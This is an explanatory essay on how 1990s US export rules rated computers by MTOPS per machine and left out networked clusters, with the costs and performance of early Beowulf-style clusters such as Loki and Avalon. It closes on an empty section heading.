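# Commodity computer clusters and the limits of per-system computing thresholds

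## What the 1990s export limits measured, and how parallel computers work

A computer cluster is a group of separate computers that work together on one job. A commodity cluster uses mass-market computers linked by ordinary networking equipment. In the 1990s, such clusters became a problem for United States export law, which required a licence to ship a computer above a set performance level to certain countries. The level applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could import many machines below it and link them into a system that exceeded it. Current rules on AI chips and on the training of AI models also use numerical thresholds, and their drafters have had to decide which machines to count together.

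### Why the United States controlled computer exports

High performance computers are dual-use goods. A machine that forecasts the weather can also help design a warhead. The US government weighed promoting exports against keeping its military lead and denying other countries the technology for weapons of mass destruction, according to *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

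*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service paper, lists nuclear and conventional weapons programmes, encryption and military operations among the areas in which the executive branch considered these computers critical. It adds that computing power alone does not make a weapon. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests. Few countries have carried out such tests, and those that have guard the data closely. For a country with this data, a faster computer can reduce or remove the need for further tests, which can help it hide its progress.

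In 1998 the Department of Energy studied how much high-performance computers could help nuclear weapons programmes, and GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) reports the findings. A country new to nuclear weapons would probably manage only simple designs, for which personal computers are adequate. China's programme could gain the most, particularly under a ban on nuclear testing. India and Pakistan had tested devices in May 1998 and might now make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit used in the export rules).

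### The rating of a single machine

The Commerce Department began using MTOPS for licensing decisions in 1991. A computer's rating, its composite theoretical performance (CTP), was calculated from its hardware design without running a program, using a formula for combining several processors. GAO noted in 1998 that a higher rating meant greater raw speed in principle but did not show how fast a given machine would run a given program. Officials, industry representatives and academics who met in December 1997 concluded that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. By 2000, government and industry experts were telling GAO that the measure left out the time a processor takes to fetch data from memory and the way processors exchange data.

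The rating applied to the machine as the exporter shipped it. GAO describes a computer with four processor slots but only one processor. It would probably not need an export licence, and the customer could then buy three more uncontrolled processors to fill the empty slots.

The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department's licensing office, dealt with part of this gap in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), the rule that set up the system of the later 1990s. Exporters could not use a general licence, a standing permission that needed no application, for parts they knew would take a computer past the limit. The safeguard therefore depended on what the exporter knew, and buyers could enlarge some machines without the seller's help or knowledge. When GAO asked government agencies in 1998 whether countries of concern had upgraded American machines in breach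 of the restrictions, the agencies provided no evidence that any had. Clusters made the problem larger, because each computer in a cluster was a complete machine with its own rating and could be shipped separately.

### Country tiers and thresholds

The 1996 rule placed every country in one of four tiers. Officials assigned countries by six criteria, including weapons programmes of concern, the quality of a country's own export controls and its relations with the United States. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) describes Tier 1 as close allies, Tier 2 as countries of minimal security concern, Tier 3 as countries of potential proliferation or security concern, and Tier 4 as states that supported terrorism. In 1996 exporters could send computers of any rating to Tier 1 and computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS to Tier 2 without an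 individual licence, while exports to Tier 4 were almost completely banned.

Tier 3 had 50 members in 1996, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Most of the argument about clusters concerned this group. It had one threshold for civilian buyers and a lower one for military buyers until October 2000, when a single threshold replaced them. The table gives the MTOPS rating above which an export to Tier 3 needed a licence, and the date each level took effect.

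| Announced | Civilian users | Military users |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 1995 | 7,000 (22 January 1996) | 2,000 (22 January 1996) |
| 1 July 1999 | 12,300 (3 August 1999) | 6,500 (23 January 2000) |
| 1 February 2000 | 20,000 (10 March 2000) | 12,500 (14 August 2000) |
| 3 August 2000 | 28,000 (13 October 2000) | 28,000 (13 October 2000) |
| 10 January 2001 | 85,000 (19 January 2001) | 85,000 (19 January 2001) |
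| 2 January 2002 | 190,000 (3 March 2002) | 190,000 (3 March 2002) |

The government could require a licence for a computer of any rating, even one below the threshold, if the buyer worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles.

The long delays for military users came from Congress. A law of November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above a certain rating to Tier 3, and then gave the Defense, Energy and State Departments ten days to object. The president could raise the notification level only 180 days after reporting to Congress, a wait that Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000. The bureau explained in the Federal Register (2000), the government's daily record of rules, that it timed its increases for military users to match. The military level of 12,500 MTOPS therefore came into force eleven days after the president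 announced its replacement.

Sources differ on when the 28,000 level took effect. GAO says it took effect immediately in August 2000, consistent with the president's letter to Congress. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which changed the regulations, took effect on 13 October. *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, a summary for exporters, gives the same date.

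Officials gave two reasons for the 1996 levels. They expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available abroad within two years, and they had found a significant number of strategic uses for computers at and above 10,000 MTOPS. The second reason became much weaker in 1999, when the White House fact sheet *Export Controls on Computers* reported that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between levels of computing power by their military usefulness. After that, officials based the levels mainly on availability. They set the 28,000 MTOPS level, for instance, just above the 26,000 MTOPS rating of an eight-processor computer that manufacturers expected to sell widely in early 2001. In the same revision, the bureau stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers. The distinction had rested on a judgement, which the agencies no longer held, that eight-processor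 systems were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cites clusters of personal computers among the reasons for the next level. The Federal Register notice (2002) that raised the level to 190,000 MTOPS cites the wide availability of computers in general; McLoughlin and Fergusson connect that figure with a popular 32-processor server. In a little over six years the civilian threshold had risen 27-fold and the military one 95-fold. On 24 April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a new formula, adjusted peak performance, whose unit is the weighted teraflop, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, as the Bureau of Export Administration was by then called.

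### How parallel computers work

GAO warned against rating a cluster by multiplying the rating of one machine by the number of machines, because this leaves out the time the machines spend distributing tasks and exchanging intermediate results. That time depends on the program as well as the hardware.

Early fast computers such as the IBM 704 performed one operation per instruction, in sequence. Vector supercomputers, which appeared from the late 1960s onward, could use one instruction to repeat an operation on many numbers. Both designs kept the work inside a single machine. In parallel processing, a programmer breaks a problem into parts, and many processors work on them at the same time. The added speed comes from the number of processors, so none of them has to be exceptionally powerful.

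The processors need to share data. In a shared-memory computer they all read and write one common memory, so a result from one processor is quickly available to the others. The hardware has to keep that memory consistent for every processor, which becomes difficult and expensive as the number of processors grows. In a distributed-memory computer each processor, or small group of processors, has its own memory. If a processor needs a number held in another's memory, the program must send it as a message. A cluster has distributed memory. Each computer in it is called a node, and the links between the nodes form the interconnect.

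An interconnect has a bandwidth, the amount of data it can carry per second, and a latency, the delay before a message starts to arrive, however short the message. Good office networks of the late 1990s had a bandwidth of roughly 100 million bits per second and a latency of roughly 100 microseconds. At those figures, a message of 10,000 bytes takes 0.9 milliseconds, of which 0.8 is transmission time and 0.1 is latency. A program that sends the same data as a thousand ten-byte messages, one after another, incurs the delay a thousand times and needs about 100 milliseconds. Nearly all of that time is latency, so more bandwidth would hardly help.

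Engineers call a system tightly coupled if its processors exchange data through shared memory or very fast links, and loosely coupled if they use a slower network. A program's granularity is the amount of computation it does for each exchange of data. A coarse-grained program computes for a long time between exchanges and can run well on a loosely coupled cluster. A fine-grained program exchanges data so often that the processors in such a cluster spend much of their time waiting.

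### Amdahl's law

Even with a perfect interconnect, extra processors bring diminishing returns. Almost every program has some steps that must happen in order, such as reading the input or combining the final results. The computer architect Gene Amdahl drew attention to the consequence in 1967. If a fraction *s* of the running time is serial in this sense and *N* processors divide the rest equally, then

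speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one processor and 5% of it is serial. With 64 processors, the serial part still takes 5 minutes, while the other 95 minutes of work shrink to 95/64, or about 1.5 minutes. The whole job takes about 6.5 minutes, so the program runs about 15 times as fast. On average, each processor does useful work for about a quarter of the time. Doubling the processors to 128 raises the speed-up to about 17. No number of processors can raise it to 20, because the 5 serial minutes remain.

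Together, 64 machines of 1,000 MTOPS each have a peak of 64,000 MTOPS, more than twice the Tier 3 export threshold of late 2000. This program would run on them no faster than on a single processor of about 15,000 MTOPS, well below that threshold. If only 1% of the program were serial, the speed-up would be about 39.

Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected in 1988 that people with larger computers usually take on larger problems. The serial part often grows little when the problem grows, so its share of the running time falls and more processors stay busy. The formula also overstates the speedup in one respect, because it leaves out communication time.

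### Independent pieces and constant exchange

Ray tracing, a method of drawing realistic images, suits a cluster almost perfectly because no point in the picture depends on the colour of another. The program finds each point's colour by following the path of light through a scene. Each node receives a copy of the scene description, computes its share of the points and sends back the colours. Even over a slow network, 64 nodes can finish the picture nearly 64 times as fast as one, provided that no node receives too many of the points that take longest to compute.

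A weather model, by contrast, divides the atmosphere into cells and advances in short time steps. The new pressure, wind and temperature in a cell depend on the old values in neighbouring cells, so after every step each node must send the values along the borders of its region to the nodes handling adjacent regions. A forecast needs many steps, and one slow node or late message holds up the others.

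Adding nodes increases the amount of data exchanged relative to the computation each node does. On a flat map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, 64 nodes would each handle a block of 125 by 125 cells. Each block would contain 15,625 cells, with roughly 500 along its border, a ratio of about 31 to 1. With 10,000 nodes, each block would be 10 by 10 cells and the ratio would fall to 2.5 to 1, making the program fine-grained even though its mathematics is unchanged.

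The uses that worried the US government include both kinds of job. Searching for a cipher key is like ray tracing, because each node can try its own share of the possible keys. Many weapons simulations are more like the weather model, because pressure and heat pass between neighbouring regions at every step. Deadlines also matter. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that a space launch may need answers within microseconds, while other calculations can run for days. A network with a latency of 100 microseconds would deliver even the first message too late for such a launch.

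## How the export rules counted linked computers

The MTOPS formula could combine many processors into one rating, giving less weight to each processor after the first. It did not combine computers on an ordinary network, so a cluster on office Ethernet had no combined rating, however many machines it contained.

Both provisions were in a technical note at the end of Category 4, the computer chapter of the Commerce Control List, the US list of export-controlled goods. In the 2001 edition, entry 4A003.b covered computers rated above 6,500 MTOPS. At or below that level, exporters generally needed a licence only for Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Above it, a standing exception still allowed shipments without a licence up to the threshold for the buyer's country tier.

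### The formula for combined ratings

The note worked with computing elements, which are typically single arithmetic units. An exporter first calculated the rate *R* of each element, in millions of operations per second, from the time it took to add or multiply. The exporter then adjusted the rate for word length (*WL*), the number of bits in each number the element handled:

TP = *R* × (1/3 + *WL*/96)

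TP stands for theoretical performance. The adjustment is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers, so an element that completes one 64-bit addition per cycle at 500 MHz has a TP of 500 MTOPS.

For several elements working at the same time, the composite rating was

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

with the elements in order from fastest to slowest. The fastest counted in full. Each coefficient C set the share of an additional element's performance that entered the total. If the elements shared memory, every C was 0.75. A chip that could complete an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle counted as two elements, so at 500 MHz it would rate 500 + 0.75 × 500, or 875 MTOPS.

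If the elements had separate memories, the coefficient fell as their number grew:

| Position of the element | Coefficient before adjustment for link speed |
|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 |
| 257 and above | 0.30 |

Sixty-four elements of 1,000 MTOPS with fast links would thus rate 43,450 MTOPS, about two-thirds of their plain sum.

The exporter multiplied each of these coefficients by a factor for link speed, *k* = min(*S*/20, 1), where *S* is the total data rate, in megabytes per second, of the channels connected to the element. A rate of 10 megabytes per second halved the coefficient, and a rate of 20 megabytes per second (160 megabits per second) or more left it unchanged. The calculation did not include latency, which can matter more than bandwidth to a fine-grained program.

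A closing note removed the link factor for elements 2 to 12 if each was rated above 50 MTOPS. By August 2000, according to GAO, the fastest mass-market microprocessor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so in practice the link factor applied only from the thirteenth element onward.

Many machines had processors that shared memory within a group but not between groups. Exporters rated these machines in two steps, first combining the processors in each group and then combining the groups.

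### The exclusion of networks

The note also required exporters to use the formula to combine elements that shared memory and were specially designed to gain performance by aggregation. They had to do the same for groups of elements with separate memories that worked simultaneously through specially designed hardware. These conditions covered multiprocessor servers and purpose-built parallel supercomputers. Exporters had to assume that processors worked simultaneously if the maker's manual or brochure claimed they did.

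Note 4 to the same step prohibited aggregation for elements connected by local area networks, wide area networks, shared input/output connections, input/output controllers or any communication link "implemented by software". An Ethernet cluster falls within this exclusion because Ethernet is a local area network and because the nodes depend on software to pass messages.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this reading in its 2006 guide, which describes it as past practice under the CTP formula. An Ethernet cluster had the rating of its fastest single node. The same was true of clusters on industry-standard networks such as Myrinet and InfiniBand, even though cluster builders bought these networks for their speed. Exporters had to count every node only if the machines used a proprietary high-performance network, such as SGI's NUMAlink.

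Two worked examples in the guide, both using 2.6 GHz AMD Opteron processors, show how much this distinction affected a system's rating. A cluster of four-processor servers on Gigabit Ethernet is rated at 0.00624 weighted teraflops, regardless of the number of servers. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors connected by a proprietary network is rated at about 6.39. An Ethernet cluster of 1,024 servers would have the same number of processors and the same peak speed, but roughly a thousandth of the rating. These figures use the 2006 formula, which kept the network exclusion almost word for word.

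Separate shipments could still count together if they ended up in one machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* gives the example of a customer who has a 69,000 MTOPS system and wants to add 140,000 MTOPS. The exporter had to enter the total, 209,000 MTOPS, on the licence application. Each part is below the 190,000 MTOPS threshold that applied to Tier 3 from 2002, but the total is above it. The rules counted combined performance for an upgrade of this kind, but not for a network of separate computers.

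### Sixteen computers on an office network

Suppose a buyer in 2001 ordered sixteen computers of 1,500 MTOPS each and connected them by Ethernet at 100 megabits per second. Each computer was below the 6,500 MTOPS level, so the exporter could send all sixteen to most of the world without a licence, in one shipment or several.

If the formula did apply, the link speed would be 12.5 megabytes per second and *k* would be 12.5/20, or 0.625. Counting each computer as one element, the first would count in full and the next eleven at 0.75, because the closing note exempts them from the link factor. The last four would count at 0.75 × 0.625, or about 0.47:

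CTP = 1,500 × (1 + 11 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.46875) ≈ 16,700 MTOPS

| Way of counting the sixteen computers | MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Under the rules, as an Ethernet cluster | 1,500 |
| By the formula, with 100-megabit links | 16,700 |
| By the formula, with shared memory or links of at least 160 megabits | 18,400 |
| Plain sum | 24,000 |

The result depends on details of the note. Without the exemption for elements 2 to 12, the total would be about 12,000 MTOPS. If each computer contained two elements, the exemption would end after the sixth computer and the total would be about 14,200 MTOPS.

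In 1998, a single shared-memory machine with sixteen such processors, rated at 18,400 MTOPS, would have needed a licence for export to any Tier 3 buyer. Each of the sixteen separate computers was below both the civilian and the military threshold.

The cluster's actual performance would depend on the program, and none of the figures in the table predicts it. Ray tracing could use nearly all of the 24,000 MTOPS. A program with 5% serial work would run about nine times as fast as on one computer, equivalent to some 13,700 MTOPS, before accounting for communication. The formula's 16,700 lies between these figures, so it would have been a tolerable rough estimate for some programs but far too high for those that exchange data constantly. The legal figure of 1,500 would be realistic only for a program that gained nothing from the other fifteen machines.

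### Parts and links that the list did cover

Two other entries dealt with equipment for building larger systems. Entry 4A003.c covered electronic assemblies, such as processor boards, specially designed or modified for aggregation, if their combined rating could exceed 6,500 MTOPS. It applied to boards shipped loose, even if each was within the limit by itself, so a supplier could not avoid control by shipping a supercomputer in pieces.

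The entry did not cover boards designed for a product family whose largest model stayed within 6,500 MTOPS. It also did not help control clusters, because an ordinary personal computer is a finished product designed to work alone. One possible fix that GAO later listed was to rate a computer by the performance its buyer could attain instead of its performance as shipped.

Entry 4A003.g covered equipment specially designed to connect computers externally at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, a hundred times the speed of the Ethernet in the example. It exempted internal connections such as backplanes and buses, passive equipment such as cables, and two kinds of interface, communication channel controllers and network access controllers. Elsewhere in the same chapter, local area network interfaces count as network access controllers. On that definition, an ordinary network card was outside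 the entry at any speed, although equipment with network functions also had to meet the separate telecommunications rules in Category 5.

Exporters could often ship equipment above 1.25 gigabytes per second without an individual licence. The list allowed two standing exceptions for this equipment, one of them for civilian users. The Bureau of Export Administration had decided in December 1996 that if the equipment was exported as part of a computer system, the exception for the computer covered it too. A companion entry, 4A994.j, set a lower limit of 80 megabytes per second, but only for anti-terrorism controls, which applied to only a few countries.

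### Reasons for the exclusion

The drafters gave no reason in the regulation for leaving out networks, but applying the formula to them would have produced absurd results. An office with 200 personal computers of 500 MTOPS each on 100-megabit Ethernet would have rated about 34,400 MTOPS, above the Tier 3 threshold of late 2000, even if the staff used the machines only for letters and spreadsheets. The formula discounted slow links, but the same office on an older 10-megabit network would still have rated about 7,600 MTOPS, above the civilian threshold that applied until August 1999.

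Such a rating would also have been hard to administer. It would change whenever someone connected or removed a computer, and the seller of one machine would rarely know what else was on the buyer's network. Officials wanted a measure that exporters could calculate from a machine's design. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, traces the formula to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War, which adopted it in 1990. CoCom's members did not want hardware controls to depend on software, which ruled out ratings based on test programs. In 2006, BIS still held that a rating must be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and must give a single number for each computer.

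These are good reasons not to count every network, but weaker reasons to rate a dedicated cluster as a single node. Sixteen machines in one rack, bought to run one program, are more like a parallel supercomputer than an office network. The exclusion treated both alike because they can have the same wiring and software and differ in what the buyer uses them for.

Goodman and colleagues called the missing rating for networks "a technicality that avoids, but does not resolve" the underlying problem. In their view, a single figure cannot express performance, because performance depends on the application as well as the machine. A combined rating for clusters would have had the same defect. When the Commerce Department replaced the formula for integrated machines, it called the formula's method of aggregation unnecessarily complicated, with no offsetting benefit to national security (Federal Register,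 2006).

### What the exclusion cost

Because the threshold did not apply to the combined performance of networked computers, it limited only the size of the largest single machine a buyer could import without a licence. According to GAO, builders had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by 2000 with clusters of readily available parts. The Tier 3 threshold was then 28,000 MTOPS.

Officials had known about the trend from the start. In the January 1996 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration cited fast communication links and software that could run difficult problems "in parallel and on networks" among the developments transforming the computer market. The bureau used these developments to support a higher threshold for individual computers, but it did not count machines linked by a network. Ten years later, writing for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson included clusters of workstations or personal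 computers in their definition of a high performance computer.

The exclusion also weakened the ban on using a standing permission for items that an exporter knew would take a computer past the limit. On a literal reading, connecting computers by Ethernet did not raise any computer's CTP, because the technical note did not allow their ratings to be added together. So an exporter who knew that a customer was planning a cluster could argue that the ban did not apply. The separate controls on buyers working on weapons of mass destruction or missiles would still have applied.

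The government also had no reliable way to see how much computing power one buyer had collected. From January 1996, exporters had to record each shipment of computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more, including the end user's name and address, the number of computers and their ratings. These records would have helped an investigator add up a buyer's larger machines, although different sellers' records were in different places. The sixteen computers in the example were rated at 1,500 MTOPS each, so this requirement did not cover them.

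## Beowulf, Loki and Avalon: what early commodity clusters cost and delivered

Leaving networks out of the MTOPS formula mattered because networked computers could do demanding work. Between 1994 and 1998, groups at NASA, Caltech and Los Alamos National Laboratory built clusters from ordinary parts and published what they paid and how fast the machines ran. They measured speed in floating-point operations, the arithmetic used in scientific programs. A megaflops is a million such operations per second, and a gigaflops is a billion.

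### A workstation made of sixteen PCs

Scientists at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland worked with satellite data too large for a typical workstation's disk. The data stayed on a shared file server, and Ridge, Becker and colleagues explain in *Beowulf* that a scientist often had to fetch the same files over the office network several times in one session. To remove this delay, Goddard's managers asked for a gigaflops workstation costing $50,000, according to Cohen's *Computing with Beowulf* (1999). Thomas Sterling, one of the machine's designers, recalled in Linux Today's *Beowulf* that it had to be cheap enough to dedicate to a single user.

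Sterling and Donald Becker worked at CESDIS, a computer science centre that a consortium of universities ran at Goddard. According to Merkey's *Beowulf History*, they sketched the design in late 1993 and started the project in early 1994. Their first machine connected 16 personal computers with 100 MHz Intel 486 processors. The prototype cost about $40,000, roughly the price of a high-end workstation, according to Bader's *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (2026), which cites the designers' 1995 paper. The machine ran applications at 50 megaflops, a twentieth of the goal.

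The network was Ethernet at 10 megabits per second. A single Ethernet was too slow even for these processors, and switches, which let several pairs of machines communicate at once, were still expensive. Becker therefore rewrote his network drivers, the software that operates the network cards, so that each node could spread its traffic over two or more Ethernets, a technique called channel bonding.

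Becker could do this because the nodes ran Linux, a free operating system whose source code anyone may change. According to the Computer History Museum's *Beowulf-Class PC Clusters*, Linux was also chosen because it avoided the legal complications of Unix, the commercial system it resembles. It also had no per-node fee. Becker's group contributed most of the Ethernet drivers that Linux had by 2000, so other builders could use the same cards without writing their own drivers.

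Two free libraries, PVM (Parallel Virtual Machine) and MPI (Message Passing Interface), supplied standard commands for sending data between nodes. According to Merkey, this standardisation helped programs outlast the machines they were written for. Earlier parallel machines often had special connections that required their own style of programming, and the programs became useless when the machine did. A program written with PVM or MPI could also run on a cluster with different processors and a different network.

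### How a job runs on a cluster

A user starts a job from one machine, which launches a copy of the same program on every node. The message-passing library assigns each copy a number and supplies the total number of copies. Each copy can use these two figures to calculate its share of the work.

Suppose sixteen nodes, each running a copy of the same program, process a satellite image of 2,688 rows. Copy 0 takes the first 168 rows, copy 1 the next 168, and so on. Each copy reads its rows from disk, often the disk in its own node, and processes them. If the calculation at the edge of a strip depends on the strip next to it, the two copies exchange the bordering rows as messages. A copy that reaches this point early waits for its neighbour. The other copies then send their results to copy 0, which puts the strips in order and saves the image.

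Recombining the parts can take more work than this. Jim Tilton, a Goddard scientist, wrote a program that divides satellite images into regions of similar land cover. A lake that crosses the line between two sections of an image first appears as two regions, which the program must later merge. The program partly processed small sections, then repeatedly joined them until it had the whole image. Tilton ran it on the HIVE, a Goddard cluster of 128 Pentium Pro processors that cost $210,000. An image of 3,456 by 2,688 pixels took 1.4 hours, compared with 1.8 hours on 512 processors of a Cray T3E, a commercial supercomputer. Cohen attributes the HIVE's faster time to its processors having much more cache, the fast memory next to the processor, and to the program needing very little communication.

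Some jobs need almost no recombining. Michael Gross, a physicist at Goddard, compared 96 models of the universe with astronomical observations by giving each HIVE processor one model. The run took a little over a day, and he estimated it would have taken three months on the single workstation he had used before.

### Loki and Hyglac

In September 1996, a group at Los Alamos built Loki and a group at Caltech built Hyglac, each a cluster of sixteen 200 MHz Pentium Pro computers. Both used Fast Ethernet, which carries 100 megabits per second. Hyglac's builders connected every node to one switch. Loki's builders linked each node directly to four others in a hypercube, and added a switched network so that messages could avoid the longer routes through the hypercube.

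Linux Journal gives Hyglac's list price as just over $48,500. Warren and Becker's 1997 prize entry puts Hyglac and Loki at roughly $50,000 each, but a later timeline in *Avalon*, by Warren, Hagberg and colleagues, gives $63,000 for Loki. According to the timeline, Loki's parts would have cost less than $25,000 by August 1997.

The two clusters met NASA's original goal in 1996, when each reached a gigaflops on a simulation of the universe. Loki then ran a longer job, simulating the formation of galaxies with 9.75 million particles. Every particle attracts every other, which makes about 48 trillion pairs to calculate at each time step. The program, a treecode, avoids most of this work by treating a distant clump of particles as a single mass. Warren and Becker estimate that this is about 100,000 times as efficient as calculating every pair. The nodes still have to exchange data, because a particle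 on one node is attracted by particles on all the others. Loki averaged 879 megaflops over ten days. That is a little over a quarter of the 3.2-gigaflops peak of its sixteen Pentium Pros, each of which can complete at most one floating-point operation per clock cycle.

The entry won the 1997 Gordon Bell prize for price/performance, an award for parallel computing on real problems. In the same year, NASA researchers joined two clusters at Goddard into one with 199 processors and ran a fluid-flow program on it at 10.1 gigaflops, according to Merkey. A 140-node cluster at Caltech reached 10.9 gigaflops on a problem like Loki's.

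### Avalon

Michael Warren and colleagues at Los Alamos met on 2 February 1998 to discuss a larger cluster. They ordered 50 computers on 10 March and 20 more a week later. The machines arrived on 10 April with Linux installed, and the cluster was running three days later. Unpacking the nodes and attaching the cables took 28 hours of labour. The first 70 nodes cost $152,175, including the network.

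Each node had one 533 MHz Alpha processor from the Digital Equipment Corporation. Tech Monitor pointed out that Cray used the same chip in the T3E. Fast Ethernet cards connected the nodes to four ordinary switches, and a fifth, faster switch linked those four. In September the group doubled the cluster to 140 nodes, bringing the total price to $313,082. The five switches and their high-speed connectors accounted for about $42,000 of this, or 13%.

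The group entered Avalon for the TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest computers by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of simultaneous equations. Linpack suits clusters fairly well because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of equations while the data grows only with the square, so larger problems have coarser granularity. Avalon reached its highest speed on a problem of 62,720 equations, whose coefficients fill about 31 of its 36 gigabytes of memory. It ran at half that speed on 25,200 equations, according to TOP500.

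Software changes also raised the measured speed. On 6 April a new mathematical library doubled the Linpack speed of a single test node from 0.2 to 0.4 gigaflops. On 15 April the full system of 68 processors ran at 16.8 gigaflops with a standard version of MPI, and at 19.3 later that day after the group inserted its own message-passing library into that version. Neither change would have affected an MTOPS rating, which depends only on the hardware.

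With 68 processors, Avalon was the first Linux cluster on the TOP500 list, ranking 314th in June 1998 according to TOP500 and 315th according to its builders. With 140 processors, it reached 48.6 gigaflops and ranked 113th in November. It would have ranked around 50th by peak speed.

Real programs ran more slowly than Linpack. The group repeated Loki's galaxy simulation on the original Avalon, which sustained 6.78 gigaflops over 26 hours, 7.7 times Loki's speed. Avalon's peak was about 23 times Loki's, so the simulation achieved only about a third of the theoretical gain. The published figures do not show how much of the shortfall came from the network and how much from each node's memory, which can also be too slow for a faster processor.

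In another run Avalon simulated a shock wave deforming a solid made of 60 million particles. The job took 332 hours and 1.12 × 10¹⁶ operations, an average of about 9.4 gigaflops. Like the weather model, the program exchanged data between neighbouring regions, but each node did a lot of computation between exchanges. If 70 nodes share 60 million particles equally and each share forms a cube, only about 6% of the particles are in the outer layer. After the upgrade, the particle program ran at 29.6 gigaflops and the galaxy program at 18. The group's entry won the 1998 Gordon Bell prize for price/performance.

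| Cluster | Processors | Price | Peak (gigaflops) | Linpack (gigaflops) | Real program (gigaflops) | Price per megaflops on a real program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Beowulf, 1994 | 16 | about $40,000 | – | – | 0.05 | $800 |
| Loki, 1996 | 16 | $50,000 to $63,000 | 3.2 | – | 0.88 | $57 to $72 |
| Hyglac, 1996 | 16 | $48,500 | 3.2 | – | about 1 | about $49 |
| Avalon, April 1998 | 70 (68 for peak and Linpack) | $152,175 | 72.5 | 19.3 | 6.78 (galaxies) | $22 |
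| Avalon, September 1998 | 140 | $313,082 | 149 | 48.6 | 18 (galaxies), 29.6 (solid) | $17, $11 |

### Comparison with commercial machines

On Linpack, Avalon's first version cost $7.90 per megaflops and its second cost $6.40. Los Alamos National Laboratory quoted Warren in 1998 as saying that the cheapest commercial computer as fast as the first version, about 20 gigaflops, cost "well over a million dollars". That would be more than $50 per megaflops, at least six times Avalon's price.

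The largest commercial systems were somewhat better value. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 1996 and 1997, cost about $46 million and reached 1.34 teraflops, according to Bader. That is about $34 per megaflops, still more than five times Avalon's figure, although ASCI Red was a year or more older and component prices were falling fast. ASCI Red was also nearly 28 times as fast as Avalon, and its nodes exchanged data at up to 800 megabytes per second, compared with 12.5 megabytes per second in each direction over Avalon's Fast Ethernet links.

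Avalon supplied over 15,000 node-hours a week. Warren and colleagues calculated that equivalent time on the laboratory's central computers would have cost at least $45,000 a week. At that rate, seven weeks of equivalent time would have cost as much as buying Avalon.

These comparisons cover hardware, assembly and, in the last case, machine time. They hold only for programs that run well on a cluster, and they exclude the cost of writing those programs. The builders doubted that commercial suppliers were overcharging, since many of the suppliers had gone bankrupt. They suggested that software might explain the price difference, because developing an operating system to satisfy every supercomputer user could cost ten times as much as developing the hardware. Sterling and Savarese thought the tenfold price advantage mattered less for the money saved than for the extra computing power a fixed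 budget could buy.

### Slow links, harder programs and hidden labour

Ridge and colleagues acknowledge that the network had relatively long delays and modest bandwidth, and advise programmers to have each node keep calculating while its messages are in transit. They found this much harder than writing an ordinary sequential program, but thought it tolerable because most users were scientists already experienced with parallel machines. Warren said in Route Fifty's *DOE earns kudos for building fast supercomputer from spare parts* (1998) that building Avalon had been easy compared with programming it.

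Early clusters were also difficult to scale up. In 1995 the Beowulf designers said they intended to exploit only "the first order of magnitude in parallelism", or around ten processors. Three years later Avalon had 140, but its builders ran into trouble when they used more than 100 at once. Their message-passing library kept a connection open to every other node, and the Linux function that checked these connections for new messages became slow when there were many of them. Larger clusters also lacked the tools that came with commercial machines, such as software to schedule jobs for many users or detect failed nodes.

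*Linux and Supercomputing* (Bader, 2021) argues that neither the first Beowulf nor Avalon was a genuine supercomputer, because they could not perform well across the broad range of programs that supercomputers ran. David Bader, an engineer at the University of New Mexico, had built a rival cluster, Roadrunner, in 1998, with the faster Myrinet network and software for many simultaneous users, so this verdict favours his own design. The computer scientists Gordon Bell and Jim Gray independently support part of it, having found that Beowulf clusters did badly on programs needing a large shared memory. Avalon nevertheless had about ten regular users and fifty more developing programs, for work ranging from supernovae to magnetic materials. Roadrunner's better network would not have changed its export rating, since the rules excluded Myrinet clusters as well as Ethernet ones.

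Four people maintained Avalon in their spare time, spending less than ten hours a week between them. On 25 June 1998 the builders recorded their first node failure in 47 days. The building's air conditioning caused most of the lost time, breaking down repeatedly from August 1998 into January 1999. In Route Fifty's *70 CPUs add up to big power* (1998), a systems administrator said the group was waiting only for more power in the computer room before expanding the cluster. Avalon drew about 18 kilowatts, and electricity and floor space together cost around $21,000 a year.

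The low labour figure does not account for experience. Warren's group had maintained its own message-passing library since about 1990 and had already built Loki. A buyer without similarly experienced staff could have assembled the same hardware in 28 hours, but would have needed much longer to get comparable results from programs that exchange a lot of data.

Code-breaking required less of this skill because it divides into independent searches. While testing Avalon, the group joined a public challenge to break a 95-bit example of elliptic-curve encryption. Forty-seven people solved it in 25 days, and Avalon made the largest contribution of any group.

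### Avalon and the export threshold

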